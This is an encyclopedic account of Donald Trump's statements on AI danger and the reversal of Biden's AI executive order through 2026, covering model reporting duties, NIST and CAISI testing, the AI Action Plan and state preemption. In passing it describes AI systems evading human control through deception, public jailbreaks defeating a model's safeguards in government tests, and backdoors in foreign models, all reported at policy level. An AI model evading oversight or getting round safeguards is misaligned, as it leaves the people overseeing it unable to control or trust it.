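# Donald Trump's remarks on AI danger and the reversal of Biden's AI policy

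## Biden's AI order and Trump's warnings about AI, 2023 to 2024

Donald Trump has spoken of artificial intelligence (AI) both as a grave danger and as a race the country must win. In February 2024, while he was running for a second term, The Washington Times (2024) reported his view that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there." He had already promised to cancel the main federal policy on AI safety, an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of returning to office.

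Trump's warning that AI is dangerous conflicts with his promise to reverse Biden's order only if the order's requirements addressed the harms he was describing.

### Misuse and loss of control

People who write about AI risk usually distinguish misuse from loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as in fraud, cyberattacks or weapons-making. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and that nobody can reliably stop. A deepfake (AI-made audio, image or video that passes for a real person) is misuse, since the software does what its user wants. Labels and detection tools may help against deepfakes but do little about a system that evades its operators. To address that risk, the government would first need to know how the most capable models behave.

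Biden's former deputy chief of staff said that Biden grew more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a sentient, rogue machine threatens the world, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025).

### What the order required

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can use one to direct what agencies study, write and buy, and to use powers that Congress has already granted, but not to pass a new statute. A later president can revoke the order without Congress. However, if an agency has issued a final regulation under the order, it must go through a new rulemaking to withdraw that regulation, as Divyansh Kaushik, a senior fellow at American Policy Ventures, pointed out in Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024).

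Biden therefore needed a statute behind any demand on private companies, and for the order's reporting duties he used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era. The duties applied to "dual-use foundation models". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines such a model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." The first two examples concern misuse and the third concerns loss of control, so the order covered both.

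Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing such models or planned to. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, how they protected those runs against intruders, and who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until official guidance on such tests existed, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, tools for influencing events, and whether a model could replicate itself.

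Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data center, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that peak rate, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real clusters run below their peak and would take longer.

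Section 4.2 entitled the government to information about powerful models, but it did not require developers to obtain a license or give any official the power to block a training run or a release. Kaushik described the order as largely about "information gathering."

Much of the remaining technical work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Biden gave it 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, procedures for red-team testing, and a supplement on generative AI for its AI Risk Management Framework. He also told NIST to start work on benchmarks for auditing what models can do, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity.

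One section of Biden's order covered deepfakes. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate content, detect fakes, and label AI output, for instance by embedding watermarks that are hard to remove. Commerce then had 180 days to turn the report into guidance. After that, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the government's own digital content, so that the public could trust it.

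The order also covered the government's own use of AI, except in national security systems. It directed the Office of Management and Budget to require each agency to have a chief AI officer. Where AI affected people's rights or safety, agencies would have to follow minimum practices, including checks on data quality, tests for discrimination, notice to the people affected, and human review and remedies for adverse decisions. Republicans later criticized these anti-bias rules more than any of the order's provisions on weapons or loss of control over AI models.

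### What agencies had done by January 2025

In the week Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. The institute was to support the department's duties under the order by developing standards and evaluating the most advanced models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). On August 29, 2024, the institute signed agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements were voluntary and separate from the compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act.

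Two joint tests with the UK's AI Safety Institute followed before the end of the year. NIST published the first, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on November 19. It covered biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that the model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. Publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, defeated the safeguards in most cases. In December, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 public challenges. Experts at the National Security Agency helped with the cyber tests of o1. NIST called both sets of findings preliminary. The order's definition had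 singled out a model's ability to evade human control, but neither published summary lists a test for it.

Companies had also begun filing the compulsory reports, notifying the government of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The public learned little about how those confidential exchanges worked. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the reports quarterly. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and would have required developers to disclose their plans for the following six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A final rule would have been harder to revoke, but in January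 2025 the duty to report still rested on Biden's order and lapsed with it.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance on federal agencies' use of AI on March 28, 2024. Agencies had to name chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI uses, and identify which uses affected rights or safety, as the law firm Mintz noted in *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In October 2024, Biden's administration released a national security memorandum that made the AI Safety Institute the center of the government's model testing.

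There was less left to repeal than the political debate implied. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded." That was true of the studies and one-off guidance, but not of the reporting duty, which was continuous, or the last step on deepfakes. Biden allowed 240, 180 and 180 days for the successive stages of the deepfake work, 600 in total, so guidance on authenticating government content was not due until June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

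### Trump's remarks, December 2023 to summer 2024

Trump first promised to repeal the order at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023, about a month after Biden signed it. He cited censorship as the danger, claiming that Biden's homeland security secretary had used AI against political speech, and vowed to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens," according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. Defense One found nothing in the order about social media moderation, and the closest it came was its push for watermarks and content standards.

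Trump made the "most dangerous thing" remark two months later, in an interview with Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business, which the network published on February 2, 2024. Bartiromo had asked about a central bank digital currency, which Trump also called dangerous before bringing up AI himself. He called AI "so scary" and said there was "no real solution." As an example, he cited an advertisement that showed him making a speech for a product he had never endorsed. He also called AI a "tremendous problem in terms of security," because people could alter material and even experts could not tell. The week before, a robocall imitating Biden's voice had told New Hampshire residents not to vote. Trump wanted fast action, but The Washington Times reported no specific proposal from him.

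Trump discussed AI again on *Impaulsive*, the podcast of the YouTuber and wrestler Logan Paul, in an episode recorded at Mar-a-Lago and released on June 13, 2024. He called AI "alarming" but also a "superpower," according to TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War*. He told Paul that an acquaintance had used AI to rewrite one of his speeches in about 15 seconds, and that he liked the result enough to use it. He expected speechwriters to lose their jobs. He also returned to the fake advertisement, which was so convincing that he wondered, "Did I forget that I made that commercial?", according to The Hill's *Trump says one of his speeches was 'rewritten with AI'*.

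Trump then described how a deepfake might start a nuclear war. In his scenario, someone fakes a video of the US president announcing that 13 missiles will land in 12 minutes and 59 seconds. The leader of the target country cannot tell whether the video is real. Trump said a code could settle the matter, but there might be no time to check it, so the country fires back at an attack that never happened. He had asked Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, whether Russia or China could tell that the speaker was not him, and Musk had said there was "no way" they could.

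TIME recalled a similar danger from 1983, when a Soviet early warning system wrongly showed five incoming missiles and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, chose to ignore it. However large the catastrophe, Trump's scenario is still about misuse, because the machine only carries out a forger's plan. His fear and Biden's order overlapped most in OMB's unfinished task of helping people tell real government messages from fake ones. A label or digital signature probably would not reassure a foreign general with twelve minutes to decide, but nothing else in the order addressed the problem so directly.

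In the same conversation, Trump also told Paul that "we have to take the lead over China" and complained that environmentalists might hold the country back by objecting to the electricity AI needs. He said that "super geniuses" he had met in San Francisco had given his campaign $12 million.

A week later, on June 20, he was a guest on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors, including David Sacks, who had recently held a fundraising dinner for him. In the remarks on AI quoted in Gizmodo's *Donald Trump Spews Word Salad About AI During All-In Podcast*, Trump talked about electricity and competitiveness and named no danger from the technology. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Says Gas, Nuclear Will Provide 'Tremendous Electricity'* reported that he similarly told the podcaster Shawn Ryan that gas and nuclear plants would supply the power to beat China.

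Deepfakes account for nearly all the harm from AI that Trump described in these appearances. He also mentioned censorship, a trade he expected to disappear, and the prospect of losing to China, but not loss of control. His remark that there was "no real solution" seems to have been about deepfakes, since the example he gave straight afterwards was the fake endorsement. Trump appeared on fourteen podcasts or video streams during the campaign, according to Salvati's *Impaulsive*, and he may have said something about runaway AI in one of the longer conversations that the press did not pick up.

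### The platform pledge

On July 8, 2024, the Republican National Committee adopted a party platform that made the promise official. Its two sentences on AI appear between cryptocurrency and space, under the heading "Champion Innovation." The first pledges to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order" on the grounds that it hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" (Republican Party, 2024). The second promises AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The platform came five months after Trump's interview with Bartiromo, and its AI passage describes only the order as dangerous.

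The committee would not say which ideas it meant. It most likely meant the passages on equity and the anti-bias rules for federal agencies, which some Republicans had already attacked. Nextgov's *Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order* (2024) mentions a "no woke AI" amendment in the Senate. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, had criticized attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D," referring to the computing thresholds, which count arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, argued that the order put new burdens on small firms and risked losing America's lead to China. In a statement that Defense One carried, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that Biden should have gone to Congress and that a 110-page order had turned a bipartisan subject into a partisan one.

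Szabo's complaint about small firms doesn't apply well to the reporting requirements, because few small firms train models with 10^26 operations. Companies that did had to submit information but could then continue their work.

The order's supporters mostly responded by warning about what repeal would take away. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told TIME that repeal would "feel like going back to ground zero." David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said that agencies would be "flying blind" about whether their own systems worked or merely sorted people by race or sex. Kaushik said that without the reports, officials would lack the facts they needed to write good rules later. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, used the platform's language against the Trump campaign, saying that if the campaign thought national security safeguards were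 radical liberal ideas, that should concern every American.

Supporters could also cite polls. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be first. The wording makes the careful option sound like common sense, so the figure probably overstates the demand for regulation. In a fall 2023 Ipsos poll about the order's contents, more than 70% in each party backed steps such as standards and tests for AI safety, but only 39% of Republicans backed its provisions on skilled immigration.

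Trump never explained which parts of Biden's order he objected to. In November 2024, after he won the election, technology trade groups backed by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were asking Congress to preserve the AI Safety Institute and write its work into law. Trump had not said what he would do with the institute, and his transition team did not answer when the Associated Press (2024) asked.

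## The revocation of Biden's order and the AI Action Plan, January to July 2025

Trump reversed Biden's policy by canceling Biden's AI order and, three days later, telling officials what to do with the work agencies had done under it.

### The two January orders

On January 20, Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order is item (ggg) on the list, between an order ending COVID-19 vaccine requirements for federal workers and one on West Bank sanctions. In the opening section, Trump justified all the revocations together by blaming Biden for diversity programs, open borders and climate policy, and did not mention AI.

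The revocation ended Biden's instructions, but agencies had already acted on many of them. Trump therefore told the directors of his Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. He also gave them 45 days to list more Biden-era orders for repeal, and gave his national security adviser the same deadline to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. The adviser's review included the October 2024 memorandum that had put the AI Safety Institute at the center of the government's model testing.

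On January 23, Trump issued *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. His advisers for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security had to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any action that "may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they could do so. OMB's director had 60 days, until March 24, to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The advisers had 180 days, until July 22, to give Trump an action plan for achieving dominance.

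So agencies would keep or drop their work from the Biden years depending on whether it got in the way of American dominance. Officials could still keep a safety measure by arguing that it served national security, one of the policy's stated purposes. But Trump did not tell them to check, before rescinding a measure, what protection would be lost.

People often confuse the two orders, partly because of how Trump worded the second. Its opening section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives," but its operative clauses revoke nothing, and it refers to Biden's order as already revoked. In a March 17 letter to Congress, printed as *House Document 119-28* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), Trump attributed the revocation to Executive Order 14148, but in a December 2025 order on state AI laws, he attributed it to Executive Order 14179.

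### What lapsed and what survived

From January 20, companies no longer had to tell the Commerce Department about their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could order such reports again.

The unfinished work on deepfakes lost its mandate too, including the guidance on authenticating government content that OMB owed agencies by June 2025.

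Most of the work agencies had finished under Biden's order stayed in place, at least for a time. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) pointed out that the revocation did not address the actions agencies had taken under the order. The review Trump ordered on January 23 had to deal with those separately.

OMB could not simply drop its rules on agencies' use of AI, because Biden's order was only one of three sources for them. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, identified the other two as the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2020 and 2022. OMB therefore rewrote the rules. The new memoranda are dated April 3, 2025, ten days past Trump's deadline, and OMB released them on April 7, according to Mintz (2025).

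Biden's OMB had divided risky uses of AI into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" ones. Trump's OMB merged these into one category, "high-impact" AI, which covers largely the same systems. According to Covington (2025), an agency must test such a system, plan for its risks and assess its impact before deploying it. The agency must then monitor the system, train the people who oversee it, offer human review and appeals, and collect feedback from users and the public. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, as under Biden. Chief AI officers also kept their posts, though the White House recast them as "change agents and AI advocates" in a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk.

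The cuts mainly affected equity protections. Friedler and Selbst found that bias was no longer a priority, and Covington noted that some extra safeguards for rights-impacting systems had gone. OMB also shortened the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. It removed a range of education systems, such as those that detect cheating, and AI that protects elections and voting infrastructure. According to Brookings, it also removed AI that copies a person's likeness without consent. That omission is odd given how often Trump had complained about fake videos of himself, although the list covers only federal agencies' use of AI, not private forgeries.

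Some of the new rules are stricter than the old ones. Agencies that exempt a system from the safeguards must now disclose the exemption publicly, and vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. But agencies got until April 2026 to make their systems comply, while Biden's deadline had been December 1, 2024.

Friedler and Selbst found the continuity more remarkable than the changes. Friedler had contributed to Biden's memorandum, so she has an interest in its legacy, but Brookings had already reached the same view in May 2025. One expert told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that there was "more overlap than I expected."

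The AI Safety Institute's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived, because they had never depended on the reporting duties. The government later renegotiated them, and a spokesperson called them "ongoing" in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### Vance in Paris and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

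The administration's language changed faster than its rules for agencies. On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety," according to the text The Spectator published as *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

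Vance set out four priorities, according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025): making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and protecting workers as the technology grows. He also refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

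Vance said that a focus on opportunity did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in The Daily Signal, 2025). He argued that too much caution holds back innovation and encourages censorship, and his main example was the Digital Services Act, a European law on online content. Someone could criticize that law and, without contradiction, favor testing whether AI models can help with weapons.

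On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He added that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but did not name any that the institute had imposed.

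CAISI kept much of the old institute's work. It stayed within NIST, and it still writes voluntary guidelines and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The AI Safety Institute had issued draft guidelines covering the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to the news article *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick kept that subject on his list for CAISI but told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

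The word "demonstrable" seems to favor dangers that testers can already show over those that more capable systems might bring. Lutnick did not mention loss of control. In practice the change may have been small, because neither of the institute's two published summaries from 2024 listed a test for loss of control.

Lutnick also gave CAISI several jobs more related to competition. It was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behavior in foreign systems, and serve as industry's main contact in government. It was also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

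Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. That is a fair reading of Lutnick's statement, but CAISI's testing changed less. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, two people familiar with CAISI said it was still testing frontier models, the most capable models of their day, as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on OpenAI's models, was still its head of AI safety.

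### The AI Action Plan

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on July 23, a day after the 180-day deadline. Its official authors were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, an investor and Trump's adviser on AI and crypto; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser. The plan is 23 pages long, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The White House (2025) counts more than 90 recommended actions in it.

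The actions fall under three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, research, and the use of AI by business, government and the military. It also supports open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and lets developers decide whether to release them. The second, on infrastructure, covers permits for data centers, the electricity grid and chip factories. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers exporting American AI to allies and tightening controls on chips that might reach adversaries.

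Several recommendations would remove concerns that Biden's administration had raised. The text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA recommends that NIST delete references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also recommends that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias." Under the plan, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, should review the investigations it opened under Biden and drop legal theories that unduly burden AI. Agencies with discretionary AI funding should consider a state's AI laws and limit the money if those laws would make it less effective. The plan also recommends that the federal government not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it does not define the word.

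The plan also discusses danger more than Vance's speech or Lutnick's statement might have suggested. It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future," and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks together with their developers. The passage appears under the pillar on diplomacy and security, and part of the reasoning is that, because America leads in AI, foreign adversaries will probably soon have the capabilities American models have now.

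The plan addresses loss of control less directly. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It recommends a program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on three problems: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. The plan says this research is needed because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. People worried about AI evading its operators would want much the same research, but the plan treats unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI and does not discuss systems that work against their operators.

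The recommendation on biosecurity is firmer. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. The plan calls for enforcing this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." For cybersecurity, it proposes a center where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about AI threats. It also proposes revising federal playbooks to cover failures of AI systems.

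The AI Action Plan has a short section on deepfakes, Trump's main worry about AI in 2024, but it deals with faked evidence in court. It notes that Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. It recommends that NIST consider a formal guideline for testing deepfake detectors and that the Justice Department advise agencies on a standard for suspect evidence. These measures might help a defendant framed with a fake recording, but they would not help a foreign leader decide whether a video of the American president was real. The section does not revive Biden's unfinished plan to authenticate official messages.

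Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan. One speeds up permits for data centers and revokes Biden's January 14, 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which was not on Trump's January list, according to Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025). Another promotes exports of American AI so that other countries adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models," according to *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). The third is meant to keep diversity, equity and inclusion out of the AI models that the government uses, according to Michigan Public's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). Trump signed no separate order that day on the proposals for frontier testing and interpretability.

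### Trump's speech at the launch

Trump presented the plan at a summit in Washington, in a speech transcribed in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*. He objected to the technology's name, saying "I don't like anything that's artificial," and asked for a new one because AI was "pure genius." He insisted that he meant it, a remark the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* also reported.

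Trump gave one general warning in the speech, saying midway through that AI, like any breakthrough, had potential "for peril as well as for progress." He did not say what the peril was, and went straight on to argue that AI's "daunting power" was no reason to retreat and made it more important for America to get there first. In February 2024 he had called AI itself perhaps the most dangerous thing out there, but later in this speech, while discussing exports, he said that "the greatest threat of all is to forfeit the race."

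Trump compared AI to a "beautiful baby" that foolish rules must not stop, but he wanted some rules, which he said would have to be "more brilliant than even the technology itself." He also called for a single federal standard to replace state laws, arguing that otherwise the strictest state would set the rules for everyone. This went further than the AI Action Plan, which allowed prudent state laws.

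Trump called Biden's order one of Biden's worst, said it had made "toxic diversity, equity and inclusion ideology" a guiding principle of AI development, and referred to it as the "order on woke AI." The order did have passages on equity, but its anti-bias rules applied to federal agencies, and its demands on AI companies, including reporting duties, were about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Because of those reporting duties, the repeal affected more than "woke AI" and was somewhat at odds with Trump's warnings about AI's dangers.

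### Arguments over the reversal

The administration had a more serious argument about timing. The Action Plan said AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." Biden's order had not blocked any training run or release, so the objection was to what might have followed. Trump went further in the preamble to his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), calling Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry."

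In his July speech Trump also accused Biden's officials of wanting to confine AI to "just a few large companies" that they could censor and control. Regulation can favor large firms because they can more easily pay for compliance, but Biden's reporting requirements applied to few small firms.

Business leaders endorsed the plan in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), a collection of endorsements. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised the plan's focus on AI's benefits. The White House chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence of opinion across the industry.

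Researchers who work on AI risk were also more positive than the speeches would suggest. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the institute was particularly excited about the section on testing frontier models for national security risks. But he cautioned in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) that the plan's value would depend on how agencies and later orders implemented it. Jenny Marron of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, thought the plan showed an awareness of the balance between risk and reward, and her colleague Christopher Covino welcomed its attention to security.

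Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought many of the provisions belonged to an emerging bipartisan consensus and praised the proposed investment in interpretability. It objected to the limits on funding for states and the rule about "objective" models, which it expected to divide the parties. It thought Republicans who value state autonomy might dislike the funding limits, and Democrats worried about misinformation and bias might dislike the rule on models.

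Other critics thought the safety measures were too limited. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, cited a warning by researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that people may be losing the ability to understand advanced models. It called the plan's recommendations on the problem "modest given the potential risks." The plan also made CAISI responsible for keeping the government informed about frontier AI. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, argued that this function "largely doesn't exist" because the government has too few experts and companies keep much of what they know secret.

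Fortune (2025) described civil-rights advocates and researchers on existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future) as largely out of step with the administration. Its writer guessed that they would regain influence only if something went wrong and the public pushed back.

The plan's supporters and critics agreed more on what to test than on whether testing should be mandatory. After Biden's compulsory reports ended, only the voluntary tests remained. CAISI could examine a model if the developer agreed, but neither the federal government nor the AI companies had a legal duty to act on its findings, as Transformer noted.

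## The return of federal model testing, August 2025 to August 2026

### The speech to the United Nations

On September 23, 2025, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI could be "one of the great things ever" but "also can be dangerous," according to the transcript CNN (2025) published. He did not say what the danger was. He had just asked every country to stop developing biological weapons and blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the pandemic. He announced that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust."

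In this passage, Trump described man-made pathogens as the threat and AI as part of the remedy. He did not mention that AI might help someone make a pathogen, although his AI Action Plan had raised that risk two months earlier. He said there was "no more serious danger to our planet" than the most destructive weapons ever devised, much as he had said of AI in February 2024, and went on to talk about Iran's nuclear program.

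Inspectors cannot easily check compliance with the treaty because the equipment that makes medicines can also make weapons. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, wrote that no expert saw how AI alone could solve this. He still thought the speech mattered, because the United States had resisted verification since refusing to support a 2001 proposal, but he found no further action from the administration by early December. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) noted that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject.

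### Executive Order 14365 and state AI laws

Trump's next major step was against state regulation. In his July speech he had asked for a single federal standard, which would require preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Because a president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, Trump used Executive Order 14365, issued on December 11, 2025, to direct federal agencies to pressure states through lawsuits and funding.

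The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It could argue, for example, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider whether they could require states with such laws to agree not to enforce them while receiving discretionary grants.

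Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. He told the FTC to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful output. He cited a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as an example of a bad law, which he said might force models to give false results.

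Trump asked two advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws but exempt lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on a state's own use and purchase of AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft bill, so they do not stop the task force from suing over such laws or agencies from attaching conditions to grants. They also do not name state laws on the safety of frontier models, though the advisers could add "other topics."

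The White House published the resulting recommendations, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on March 20, 2026. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the concerns they raise, partly by consulting developers. A new model made that request look urgent less than three weeks later.

### Mythos and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

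On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

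Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to large technology companies and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The same reasoning supports government testing before release, because agencies that learn early what a model can do have time to patch their own systems.

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a "supply chain risk" in February. Rozenshtein called the designation legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. After Mythos, the White House began writing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). At about the same time, on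 April 30, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Officials apparently wanted the model for the government while limiting who else could have it.

By early May, administration officials were discussing an executive order on testing. Some wanted the government to see new models before release but have no power to block them. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a much stricter approach on May 6, saying that models should reach the public after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so his comparison implied that models would need a license before release.

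Mythos was not the only cause. A source told Axios that, before the model appeared, officials had been working on a related framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI for federal, state and local government (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026)).

### The order Trump pulled on May 21

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on May 21. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

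Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the executive order on AI. He said the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead." He also said that AI was "causing tremendous good" (Burg, 2026, *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI*).

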